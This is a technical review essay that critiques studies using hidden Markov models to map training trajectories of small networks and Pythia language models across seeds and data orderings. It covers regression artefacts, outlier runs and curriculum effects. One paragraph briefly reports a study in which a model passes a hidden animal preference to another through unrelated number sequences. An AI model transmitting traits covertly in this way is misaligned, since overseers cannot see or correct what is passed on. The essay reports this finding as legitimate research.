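A bigger problem is that time spent before convergence is bound to track convergence time. Suppose that every run has 100 checkpoints, stays in state A until it converges and then moves to state B. If three runs converge at checkpoints 20, 40 and 60, their shares of state A are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Convergence time is then exactly 100 times the share of state A, and $R^2$ is 1, even though the map is linear, there is no detour, and the HMM has identified only the moment of convergence. The dissimilarity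 of these three runs is 0.27, higher than the 0.183 for sparse parity, so runs can follow the same path and still have quite different bags.

The same argument works for any number of states. Let $r_k$ be the fraction of the time in state $k$ that comes before convergence. Then convergence time, as a fraction of the run, is

$$\frac{c_i}{T} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\, \hat P_i(k)$$

If each $r_k$ is the same in every run, a regression without a separate intercept can fit perfectly, by arithmetic alone, with $\beta_k = r_k$. States that come entirely before convergence then get a coefficient of 1, and states that come entirely after it get 0.

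In the modular-addition regression, states 1, 2 and 5, which runs pass through on the way to generalisation, have coefficients of 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95. State 3, where runs generalise, has a coefficient of −0.20. Hu and colleagues don't give the units of convergence time, but convergence takes thousands of epochs, so coefficients near 1 mean that they rescaled it somehow. Measuring it as a fraction of the run would fit these values. If they did so, the coefficients of states 2 and 5 mainly reflect the fact that these states come before convergence. State 1 is not a detour, yet its coefficient is nearly the same.

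The coefficients for sparse parity run from −0.23 to 1.13, which is also roughly within the range that bookkeeping allows. The coefficients for the altered ResNet18 fall outside that range. Its starting state has a coefficient of 1.91, well above 1, so either the fractions $r_k$ vary between runs or the units are different for that model.

The built-in link between states and convergence time is stronger when accuracy changes sharply. A grokking run enters the generalising state close to the jump in accuracy, so that state boundary nearly marks the convergence time. For the normal ResNet18, accuracy passes 60% during a slow climb, and there may be no state boundary nearby. The shape of the accuracy curve could therefore explain the high $R^2$ for grokking and the low $R^2$ for ordinary image classification, whether or not there are forks.

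To separate the two explanations for modular addition, a researcher could merge states 1, 2 and 5 into a single "before" state and repeat the regression. If $R^2$ stayed near 0.977, the choice of route would add almost nothing to the prediction. I expect $R^2$ to fall only slightly, because the three states' coefficients are close (0.98, 1.19 and 0.95).

### Coefficients without a reference point

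Because the shares of a run add up to 1, the sign of a coefficient depends on how the regression handles the intercept. For any state $r$,

$$\sum_{k} \beta_k\, \hat P_i(k) = \beta_r + \sum_{k \neq r} (\beta_k - \beta_r)\, \hat P_i(k)$$

The left side has no intercept and a coefficient for every state. The right side has an intercept and leaves out state $r$, which becomes the reference. Both give the same predictions and $R^2$, but every coefficient on the right is lower by $\beta_r$. Only the differences between coefficients are meaningful, yet the definition of a detour state uses the sign of a single coefficient, which can change with the choice of $r$.

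Hu and colleagues don't say how they handled the intercept. The usage guide for their software package, PyPI's *visualizing training*, has no regression step between training the networks and drawing the map. Software conventions don't show how they handled it either, because an intercept can be easy to leave out. In statsmodels' *Ordinary Least Squares*, an example for a widely used Python library, the user adds it by hand as a column of ones.

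The published statistics for the normal ResNet18 indicate that all 40 runs went into the regression, so $R^2$ measures the fit to those runs and not accuracy on new seeds. An $R^2$ of 0.094 with 40 runs, four free predictors and an intercept gives a p-value of 0.470, which matches the published 0.469 up to rounding. This match doesn't show whether the regression had a separate intercept, because the five shares sum to 1 and a regression on all of them contains a constant anyway. The coefficient tables include every state, so there was no reference state, and the pattern in modular addition suggests that there was no separate intercept.

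We can still calculate the results under other conventions. In the next table, we subtract either the setup's average coefficient or the coefficient of its starting state.

| Detour state | Published coefficient | Relative to the average | Relative to the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 2 | 1.19 | +0.70 | +0.21 |
| Modular addition, 5 | 0.95 | +0.46 | −0.03 |
| Sparse parity, 0 | 0.77 | +0.16 | −0.21 |
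| CIFAR-100 destabilised, 1 | 1.20 | +0.17 | −0.71 |

All four states keep a positive coefficient relative to the average, but only state 2 in modular addition keeps one relative to the starting state. In the altered ResNet18, replacing some of a run's time in the starting state with time in state 1 would make its predicted convergence earlier. Neither baseline is uniquely correct, so a researcher who calls a state a detour should say what it is being compared with. Time in state 1, for example, is associated with slower convergence than time in state 2 but faster convergence than time in state 3.

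### Forks and delays without the regression

The link between forks and delays doesn't depend on the regression, because we can compare the convergence times of runs on different routes. In modular addition, runs that entered state 5 first took an average of 2,500 epochs longer than those on the usual route. That gap is more than seven times its standard error, whether the published ± figures are standard errors or standard deviations. The way state visits are counted doesn't require runs that visit a particular state to be that much slower. The evidence is weaker for the altered ResNet18, where a few extremely slow runs may account for most of the gap, and for sparse parity, where it comes from one run.

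Hu and colleagues describe detour states as a sign that training is unstable, since these states appear only in the setups that are sensitive to the seed. The three setups with forks also have the three highest values of $R^2$, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if forks and $R^2$ were unrelated. But the six setups come from only four tasks, so they aren't independent, and the shape of the accuracy curve could explain part of the pattern. Forks and delays go together in these experiments, most clearly in modular addition, but the $R^2$ values above 0.9 make the connection look stronger than the evidence supports.

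A regression on early checkpoints would be a fairer test. A researcher could stop counting states at a fixed step before any run has converged, scale the metrics using only the checkpoints up to that step, and predict the convergence times of seeds that were not used to fit the HMM or the regression. States would then be counted over the same period in every run, which would remove the built-in link between state counts and convergence time. If the early bag of states still predicted which runs were slow, the HMM would have found an early sign of slow convergence in the weights rather than just recording the delay.

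## Language-model pretraining across random seeds

Pretraining a language model costs far more than training a small network on arithmetic, so few groups can repeat it with dozens of seeds. *Pythia* (2023), a suite of open language models for studying training, includes only one run per model size. A rigorous version with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. HMM studies of pretraining across seeds have therefore used five or ten runs per model instead of 40.

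### Five BERT runs

Hu and colleagues used existing checkpoints from the MultiBERTs, replications of the language model BERT trained with different seeds. BERT learns by filling in missing words in a text. The map of the five runs forks at state 2, where two runs go to state 0 and three go to state 3. The average weight moves in opposite directions on the two branches, then ends at about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ in every run. The fork is not visible in the pretraining loss.

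Hu and colleagues contradict themselves about how the average weight changes on the two branches. According to the map's caption, it initially falls in the two runs that go to state 0 and rises in the other three. According to the text, it rises on the branch through state 0 and falls on the other. The runs fork under either description, but a reader can't tell what the two states mean.

The difference may also be too small to matter. BERT's weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so an average of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ is roughly 500 times smaller than a typical weight. Scaling each metric within its run gives this movement the same range as a large change in the norm. Hu and colleagues point out that the MultiBERTs vary in gender bias and in how well they learn new tasks, and suggest that the branches may be related to such differences. They don't test this, and five runs would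 be too few to test it convincingly.

The data are limited in other ways too. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, count 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of the five runs. Four runs with 14 metrics therefore give the HMM about 1,600 numbers, while a five-state model with full covariance matrices has 619 free parameters. The runs also have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, so the map can't show anything that happened between those steps.

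### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues produced a much better dataset. They trained Pythia models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) with nine new seeds each and added the original run of each size, making 50 runs in total. Pythia models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of English text called the Pile. Each run has 143,000 steps of about two million tokens. Each also has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every multiple of 1,000.

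They fitted a separate HMM to the ten runs of each size, using the same 14 metrics as Hu and colleagues. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they scaled the metrics across all the seeds of a size instead of within each run, and they used five states for every size so that the maps would be comparable. Five was close to the best number of states by BIC for every size.

The maps are linear for 48 of the 50 runs. The two exceptions, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, also have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Nearly every seed takes the same path, so in this respect pretraining is closer to ordinary image classification than to grokking.

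Here, the seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Van der Wal and colleagues also released six 160M runs that change only one of the two, but they don't report maps for them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used such runs to test whether one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data. They trained a 160M model to prefer a certain animal, then trained a second model on number sequences that the first had generated. The second model clearly picked up the preference in 47% of trials when the two models shared only their initial weights, 16% when they shared only the data order, and 19% when they shared neither. Initial weights seem to have a more lasting effect on these models than data order does. It would be worth fitting an HMM to the six runs to see whether initial weights also affect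 the timing of their states more than data order does.

### When the states change

The table gives the average step of each transition, in thousands, and the resulting number of steps in each state. Van der Wal and colleagues excluded the two abnormal runs from the 410M averages.

| Size | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | Steps in states 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 | 5, 33, 34, 36, 35 |
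| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 | 7, 35, 27, 35, 39 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 | 6, 22, 30, 36, 49 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 | 2, 16, 43, 39, 43 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 | 18, 17, 38, 41, 29 |

For the four smaller sizes, each transition comes at nearly the same step in every seed. The 14M runs spend between 33,000 and 36,000 steps in each state after the first. An HMM tends to produce segments of similar length when the metrics drift steadily, so these segments are weak evidence of distinct stages. The segment lengths vary more for the 70M and 160M models.

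The HMM's unit of time is the checkpoint rather than the training step. In a 14M run, state 0 covers about 15 of the 154 checkpoints, or 10%, but less than 4% of the steps, because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000.

The 410M models are much less regular, even without the two abnormal runs. They leave state 0 after 18,000 steps on average, with a spread of 22,600. A transition can't happen before step 0, so a spread larger than the average means that at least one of these eight "stable" runs left state 0 very late. The eight runs have linear maps, but they change state at different times. Van der Wal and colleagues note this irregularity and leave it for future work.

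They also compare the states with two learning phases that they see in their other measurements, an initial phase between steps $10^3$ and $10^4$ and a "critical" phase between $10^4$ and $10^5$. The first transition falls in the initial phase for every size except 410M, and the second and third fall in the critical phase for every size. (One passage in the paper puts these two between $10^3$ and $10^4$, but their own table has them between 18,000 and 73,000.)

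This match is less impressive than it sounds. The critical phase covers 90,000 of the 143,000 steps, so cutting a run into five equal pieces would put three of the four boundaries inside it. For most model sizes, three of the four state transitions also come after the steepest part of the learning that Van der Wal and colleagues measured. They trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal representations. The classifiers' scores rose quickly until about step $10^4$ and then stayed level for most tasks, except in the smaller models.

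The sharpest changes in behaviour come even earlier. Fehlauer and colleagues took five seeds of each Pythia size and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed at each checkpoint, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They found four phases:

| Steps | Change between seeds | What the models are learning |
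|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | hardly any | almost nothing, since all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16–256 | predictions become more similar | how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | predictions become less similar | to use the context |
| after 2,000 | predictions slowly become more similar again | to use longer contexts, as in-context learning develops |

All three boundaries in this table come at or before the first HMM transition. Most runs are still in state 0 when the models learn word frequencies, begin to use context and start to develop in-context learning, which is the ability to use patterns from earlier in the same text. The HMM has few checkpoints in this period, and the learning rate is still rising from a very low value, so the weights may not move enough to justify another state. As with memorisation in modular addition, behaviour can change a lot without a state boundary.

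Only the 160M models have a first transition that matches one of these boundaries. All ten leave state 0 at the checkpoint for step 2,000, but the learning-rate warm-up also ends at about that step. The transition could reflect the start of in-context learning or just the training schedule. More seeds wouldn't separate them, because the two coincide in every seed, but a run with a longer warm-up would. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly note that early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to reveal a link with the formation of particular mechanisms, so researchers may have to intervene in training.

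### The same map, but different models

In a linear map, the metrics of different seeds follow a common path. Some evidence suggests that the seeds also produce nearly the same model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models give to words with simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the preceding words. The correlations rose and fell in almost the same way in every seed, including those of the PolyPythias. The models' probabilities first resembled word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer sequences.

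The predictions are less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models may simply have been choosing the same wrong answers, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the smallest models end training about as different from each other as they began. The larger models gradually become more alike late in training.

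These results are compatible, because two models can rely on word frequencies to the same degree and still disagree about particular words. The 14 metrics are even coarser than the statistics Michaelov and colleagues used. Seeds that share a linear map have weights that grow and spread out in similar ways, but their answers can still differ half as often as they would by chance alone.

### The two runs that went wrong

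A normal 410M run passes through states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. Seeds 3 and 4 enter state 2 early and never transition to state 3. The map for these two runs includes transitions from state 2 straight to state 4 and from state 4 back to state 0. Van der Wal and colleagues call such a return to an earlier state a fork. The word usually means a point from which different runs go to different states, and state 2 fits that meaning, because normal runs go from there to state 3.

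The table lists the three most important metrics for each of these transitions, with the changes in standard deviations.

| Transition | Runs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | normal only | median bias −0.44, $L_2$ −0.42, $\sigma(w)$ −0.50 |
| 2 → 4 | abnormal only | $\lambda_{\max}$ +1.41, $\sigma(b)$ +1.79, $\sigma(\lambda)$ +1.71 |
| 4 → 0 | abnormal only | $L_1/L_2$ +2.76, $\sigma(b)$ −2.43, $\sigma(\lambda)$ −2.99 |

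In the normal transition, the weights shrink modestly. In the first abnormal transition, the largest singular value rises sharply and the singular values spread out, so some layers start to stretch certain inputs much more than others. In the second, the spread collapses and the weights become more evenly distributed. The third brings similar changes. Accuracy drops sharply around the second and third abnormal transitions.

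Every run begins in state 0, but a run that returns to it hasn't necessarily lost what it learned. The label means only that the run's 14 metrics are closer to those of early training than to those of any other state. An HMM with five states must assign every checkpoint to one of them, and even the nearest Gaussian may describe an unusual checkpoint poorly. A sixth state for damaged networks might have been more informative, but van der Wal and colleagues used five states for every model size.

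They connect the collapse to "representation degeneration", which earlier researchers had seen in small language models. In their description, the singular values first become more uniform and then abruptly degenerate. The two abnormal runs seem to show the reverse order, since the spread of the singular values rises first and then falls. The variance of the singular values also falls if all the weights shrink, so this metric can't show a change in their relative sizes. The rise in $L_1/L_2$ is better evidence that the weights became more even, because this ratio doesn't depend on their overall size.

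### States and final accuracy

Van der Wal and colleagues then used the bag of states to predict each run's final performance. They measured this as accuracy on four multiple-choice or word-prediction tasks, scaled across the ten seeds of each model size and then averaged. Unlike convergence time, final accuracy has no built-in link to the time a run spends in each state.

But ten runs are very few for this regression. The five counts in a bag always add up to 154, so only four predictors are free, and with ten runs, four useless predictors would give an average $R^2$ of 4/9, or about 0.44. The 160M models have only three free predictors, because all ten runs spend the same time in state 0. Van der Wal and colleagues don't report p-values, so those in the last column come from an ordinary F-test.

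| Size | $R^2$ | $R^2$ by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 31M | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 70M | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 160M | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 410M | 0.99 | 0.44 | < 0.001 |

They conclude that only the 410M map predicts performance, and the p-values support this conclusion. With ten runs, even an $R^2$ of 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

The 410M result depends almost entirely on the two abnormal runs, as another table in the paper shows. The table lists ten "regression coefficients", one per seed, but a regression on five states should have one coefficient per state, so these numbers must be something else. For the 410M model, the value is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight seeds.

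The ten numbers are almost certainly the final scores that the regression assigned to each run. They add up to zero, and the average of their squares is 0.96. The outcome has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.98, so scores fitted by a regression with an $R^2$ of 0.99 should have these properties, up to rounding. The same check works for the other four rows of that table. Van der Wal and colleagues observe that only the outlier seeds have negative coefficients. If the numbers are scores, this means only that the regression gave these two runs below-average scores.

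Seed 4 alone accounts for 82% of the sum of squares. The fitted scores must closely match the real ones, so we can use them to estimate how much a much simpler model would explain. A single yes-or-no variable for seed 4 would give an $R^2$ of about 0.89, and adding one for seed 3 would raise it to about 0.98. The HMM could therefore nearly reach the published value just by giving these two runs unusual bags of states, and the differences among the other eight runs contribute almost nothing. A regression on those eight would test whether the states are related to ordinary variation in quality, although chance alone would then give an $R^2$ of 4/7, or 0.57.

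Seed 3 is also a milder case than the paper suggests. Van der Wal and colleagues define an outlier as a run whose final accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the mean, and report that seeds 3 and 4 both qualify. But seed 3's fitted average score is only 0.57 below the mean. No run other than seed 4 could be more than about 1.5 from the mean on this average, because the squares of the ten scaled scores add up to at most 10 and seed 4 accounts for 7.84 of that. Seed 3 does have loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) provides independent evidence that it also ended up unusual, reporting that the final predictions of seeds 3 and 4 both differ much more from those of the other seeds than the other seeds' predictions differ from each other.

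### Using an HMM from a smaller model

Hu and colleagues had suggested testing whether an HMM fitted to training runs of one architecture or model size works on another. If it did, researchers could fit the HMM to many cheap runs of small models and use it to interpret a large run that they could afford only once.

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted an HMM to the ten runs of a smaller size and used it, without refitting, to label every checkpoint of the 410M runs. They then counted the labels in each run and fitted a new regression to predict the 410M scores. The next table shows the $R^2$ for each HMM and the regression's predicted scores.

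| HMM fitted to | $R^2$ | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Other eight seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.18 | −1.12 | −0.21 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| 31M | 0.97 | −0.56 | −2.78 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| 70M | 0.97 | −0.60 | −2.75 | 0.19 to 0.67 |
| 160M | 0.96 | −0.58 | −2.74 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| 410M | 0.99 | −0.57 | −2.80 | 0.29 to 0.49 |

Three of the four smaller HMMs do almost as well as the one fitted to the 410M runs. None of the smaller sizes had a run with a forked map, so these three HMMs were fitted only to normal training runs, but they still assigned the two bad runs a different mix of states from the rest.

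The 160M HMM's fit to the 410M runs is weaker evidence that small and large models go through the same stages. The HMM explains 96% of the variation in the 410M scores but only 3% of the variation among the 160M models to which it was fitted. The states are the same for both sizes, and the main difference is that the 410M runs include seed 4, which went badly wrong. Weights as abnormal as those of seed 4 would probably stand out under many ways of dividing up the metrics. A good control would be to label the 410M checkpoints with five arbitrary regions of the metric space and see how often the $R^2$ passes 0.95.

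The 14M HMM also fails because of one run. It gives seed 4 an almost normal-looking bag of states, so the regression can't predict that run's very low score. Labelling a single run differently is enough to move $R^2$ from 0.97 to 0.18, which is a good reason not to give much weight to the ranking of the four sizes.

Van der Wal and colleagues call the labelling "zero-shot" because the HMM wasn't trained on 410M models. The performance prediction isn't zero-shot, because the regression was fitted to the final scores of the same ten runs it predicted. A stricter test would leave out each run in turn. With seed 4 left out, the regression would be fitted without any run that bad, and it might not identify which states signal failure. The ten runs include only one extreme failure, so checking this would require several failed 410M runs, some for fitting the regression and some for testing it.

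### Early warning

The most useful application would be to detect a bad run early and stop it. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the two abnormal runs leave the usual path long before their accuracy drops. But when they computed the bag of states from only the first part of each run, the regression couldn't predict the final scores unless that part covered at least the first 120,000 steps. Stopping a run at that point would save only 16% of its compute.

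The gap has a few likely causes. The abnormal runs first show trouble by entering state 2 early, but normal 410M runs enter it anywhere within a range of tens of thousands of steps, so early entry isn't distinctive. The missing transition to state 3 and the jumps that follow are clearer signs. In a bag of states, a jump back to state 0 appears only as extra time in that state, which takes many checkpoints to build up. A rule based on the path, such as an alarm whenever a run returns to an earlier state, would probably detect the problem sooner. Only the two abnormal runs out of the 50 would trigger this alarm.

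Even that alarm would be partly retrospective, because Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the HMM to complete runs, including the two that failed, and also used complete runs to scale the metrics. A researcher watching a 410M run in progress could use an HMM from a smaller model size instead, but would still need to scale the 410M metrics without the complete runs.

A map would also have to improve on the loss curve, which takes no extra work to get and already shows the spikes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of large open language models, describes a simple detector that flags a spike when a scaled measure of the loss exceeds a fixed threshold. It also shows why a warning from early training can't be enough for large models. Only 52% of the spikes in its 32-billion-parameter model came in the first 40% of training, compared with the vast majority for an earlier model, K2-V2.

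The optimiser may give better warning signs than the weights. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) studies spikes under Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, this average shrank steadily before each of seven loss spikes, which made the steps larger relative to the gradients. The spikes came when a measure of curvature stayed above 2 divided by the learning rate, the same threshold at which differences between runs start to grow when the loss is a simple parabola. Noise from random batches still made it hard to predict exactly when a spike would occur.

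None of the 14 metrics includes gradients or the optimiser's running averages, so an HMM fitted to them can detect this process only through its effect on the weights. Adding such metrics would be easy, but the Pythia checkpoints may be too far apart for them to help. In the 10-million-parameter transformer, the running average shrank by about 0.1% per step, which would halve it in about 700 steps, while the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. An HMM meant to give early warning would need measurements recorded during training, much more often than people usually save the weights.

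## Pretraining on the same data in a different order

Each PolyPythias seed shuffles the training text differently, but any two random shuffles contain about the same mix of text at every stage of training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) changes the order much more by sorting the text from easy to hard, a practice called curriculum learning. It uses an HMM to test whether the sorted runs pass through different latent states from the shuffled ones.

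### Three ways to sort the Pile

Elgaar and Amiri cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens, as in the original Pythia recipe, and used the same samples in every run. One ordering is a random shuffle. The other three sort the samples by a score, lowest first:

| Ordering | Score of a sample |
|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | average age at which people learn its words |
| Word frequency | average Zipf value of its words, which is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words |
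| Verb variation | number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs |

A word that occurs once in a million words has a Zipf value of 3. A sample with 100 verbs, 60 of them different, has a verb variation of 6.

A sample is "easy" here if language models have a low loss on it. The scores correlate with the loss at 0.62 for age of acquisition, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.76 for verb variation. The frequency ordering therefore starts with the samples that have the rarest words. These are often code, web addresses or structured data, which are fairly predictable. The other two orderings also put a lot of code and markup near the start, partly because the scoring software gives default values to anything outside its English dictionaries. So the curricula change both the kind of text a model reads at each stage and its difficulty, and an effect of the ordering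 could come from either.

Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on all four orderings, for 300 billion tokens each, and a 1-billion-parameter model on the shuffled and verb-variation orderings only. They kept the optimiser, learning rate and batch size the same throughout. They used three seeds per ordering for the 14M and 31M models and one for the larger sizes.

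The long training matters for the HMM. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained many more models (over 200) with a wider range of curricula, but on at most 100 billion tokens, or about 48,000 steps on the Pythia schedule. The 14M runs of van der Wal and colleagues were still in the third of their five states at that point, so a study of that length could have missed the last two.

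### One HMM for four orderings

States from separately fitted HMMs aren't comparable, so Elgaar and Amiri fitted one HMM jointly to the 14M model's runs on all four orderings, using the same 14 metrics as Hu and colleagues. A state then means the same thing in every run. They tried one to 20 states, and five scored best on both BIC and the Akaike criterion.

The runs from all four orderings go through the same sequence of states but spend different amounts of time in each. The frequency runs stay longer in the phase that Elgaar and Amiri call P2, while the age-of-acquisition and verb-variation runs stay longer in P3. Because the model was fit to all the runs jointly, Baum–Welch could have placed a state that only the sorted runs visited if sorting the text had moved the weights into a region that shuffled runs never enter.

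The share of time that a sequence spends in a state is its fractional occupancy, a term used in osl-dynamics' *HMM*, a tutorial for software that analyses brain recordings. It is the same quantity as a state's share in the bag of states. Two runs can have the same path but different occupancies:

| Run | Latent states in order | Path | Occupancy of states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 2/6, 3/6, 1/6 |
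| B | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 2/6, 1/6, 3/6 |

Both differences in this example arise because run B moves from state 2 to state 3 two checkpoints earlier. The published result could likewise arise because the frequency runs move from P2 to P3 later than the others, which would give them more time in P2 and make the other curricula's time in P3 look long by comparison. When five states always come in the same order, the four times at which a run changes state describe its whole path, so a table of those times would be more informative than the occupancies.

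Elgaar and Amiri show the occupancies in a chart and don't list the step counts, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. In the PolyPythias runs, the last three transitions had spreads of 2,200 to 3,500 steps among ten 14M seeds. If Elgaar and Amiri's runs vary as much, the gap between the averages of two orderings, with three seeds each, has a standard error of about 1,800 to 2,900 steps. An ordering would have to shift a transition by roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps, or 3 to 4% of the run, to clearly exceed the variation between seeds.

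The random ordering is also a single shuffle of the Pile. Some of the differences in timing might appear between any two orders, so a second shuffle would be a useful control. The ten 14M PolyPythias runs could provide one without new training, because they use the same model, data and settings with different shuffles.

### Could five states have shown a new phase?

Elgaar and Amiri conclude that curricula don't create new phases. The joint fit is evidence for this, but the HMM could miss quite a large difference between orderings, because representing it with a separate state would add many parameters.

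Suppose that every run spends 30 checkpoints in a certain state, and that the runs of one ordering sit $\delta$ standard deviations away from the rest while they are there. With 12 runs, the state covers 360 checkpoints. If all four orderings share it, its variance in that direction grows from 1 to $1 + 3\delta^2/16$. Giving the unusual ordering its own state would avoid this and raise the log-likelihood by

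$$180\,\ln\!\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{16}\,\delta^2\right)$$

With full covariance matrices, a sixth state adds 130 parameters. If each run has the usual 154 checkpoints, the gain must exceed about 490 to lower the BIC, which requires $\delta$ to be nearly 9. To lower the Akaike criterion, the gain must exceed only 130, which requires a $\delta$ of about 2.4. BIC alone would therefore be a very insensitive test. The result is considerably stronger because the two criteria agree, provided that Baum–Welch found the best six-state fit, which it may not have.

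The scaling could also hide a difference between orderings. If Elgaar and Amiri scaled the metrics within each run, as Hu and colleagues did, they removed any constant gap before fitting the HMM.

Even if the runs truly share a sequence, it may have little to do with what the models learn. All 12 runs use the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay, which make the size of the weights change in a similar way whatever the text. As with the image classifiers, a steady drift would be enough to give every run the same sequence. A curriculum that could reverse the sequence would be more surprising than one that could speed up or delay some of the transitions.

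The result also comes from one model size. A joint fit to the 31M runs would be easy to add, since three seeds per ordering already exist. One could also fit the HMM to three of the orderings and compare the likelihood of the fourth with that of a new seed from one of the first three. If the fourth ordering fitted much worse than the new seed, the orderings would differ in a way that the shared labels don't show.

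Michaelov and colleagues provide some independent support for a common course of training. They found that the behavioural phases in models' word probabilities were similar across training datasets as well as seeds. Their simple statistics, which also include how close a word's meaning is to the context, explained up to 98% of the variance in those probabilities. Sorting the Pile is a harsher change in one respect, because a model on the frequency ordering is trained on a lot of code before much ordinary prose. Applying the same analysis to these checkpoints would test whether the behavioural phases still appear under that ordering.

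### Same states, different models

The orderings produce different models. Elgaar and Amiri report average accuracy on eight tasks, but one of them, the Winograd Schema Challenge, distorts the averages. Scores on it jump between 35.9% and 62.8%, and many models of different sizes get exactly 36.5%, as they would if they gave the same answer to every question. The next table averages the other seven tasks.

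| Size | Shuffled | Word frequency | Age of acquisition | Verb variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 32.1 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| 31M | 35.1 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 36.7 |
| 70M | 39.4 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| 160M | 43.0 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.8 |
| 410M | 49.6 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 1B | 52.5 | n/a | n/a | 52.0 |

Every curriculum beats the shuffled ordering in models of up to 160M parameters, by as much as 2.7 points, but the advantage disappears at 410M. If the unreliable eighth task is included, the shuffled 410M model leads by about 3 points, nearly all of which come from that task.

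Scores on individual skills differ much more between the models than the average scores do. Elgaar and Amiri also used BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. On superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", the shuffled 14M model scored 61.9% and the three sorted ones scored between 26.3% and 35.5%. On a type of question with a missing object, the model trained on data sorted by verb variation scored 54.6% and the shuffled one scored 42.4%. The scores differ this much even though the models' weights went through the same five latent states in the same order.

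Elgaar and Amiri then looked for a cause in two other measurements. The first is the gradient noise scale, which compares how much the gradient varies from sample to sample with the size of the average gradient:

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G \rVert^2}$$

Here $G$ is the average gradient and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the individual gradients, not of an HMM state. A high noise scale means that much of each update is noise. In the 14M to 70M models, the shuffled runs tended to have a higher noise scale than the sorted ones, especially late in training. The gap was smaller and less consistent at 160M and 410M.

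Sorting can lower the noise scale $\mathcal{B}$ without improving the network. Suppose half of the samples have a gradient of 1 and the other half a gradient of 3. A shuffled run draws from both halves, so the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.25. A sorted run with identical weights reads only the first half at first, so its variance and noise scale are both zero. If Elgaar and Amiri measured the noise on the text each run was reading at the time, some of the gap reflects how similar neighbouring samples are. Measuring every checkpoint on the same random batches would remove this effect.

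They also give a theoretical reason to expect a curriculum to make training more stable. In an idealised convex problem, gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$ ends up at an average squared distance from the optimum of at most $\eta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature. They assume that hard samples have noisier gradients, so postponing these samples keeps the bound low, but the theorem guarantees this only early in training. A fully sorted run has its hardest samples at the end, which is when the shuffled runs seem to do worse, so the theorem doesn't explain the late benefit.

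The second measurement is the singular entropy of the output head, the matrix that turns the network's final representation into a score for every possible token. In a small model this representation has few dimensions compared with the number of tokens, so the head can't express every pattern in the language, and small models can get worse late in training as a result. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ are the head's singular values and $p_i$ is each one's share of their sum, the singular entropy is

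$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i \ln(r\,p_i)$$

Despite its name, this measure increases as the singular values become less even. It is zero when they are all equal and $\ln r$ when a single one makes up the whole sum. In models up to 160M, it rose sharply near the end of the shuffled runs but stayed lower in the sorted ones. At 410M, it hardly differed between the orderings.

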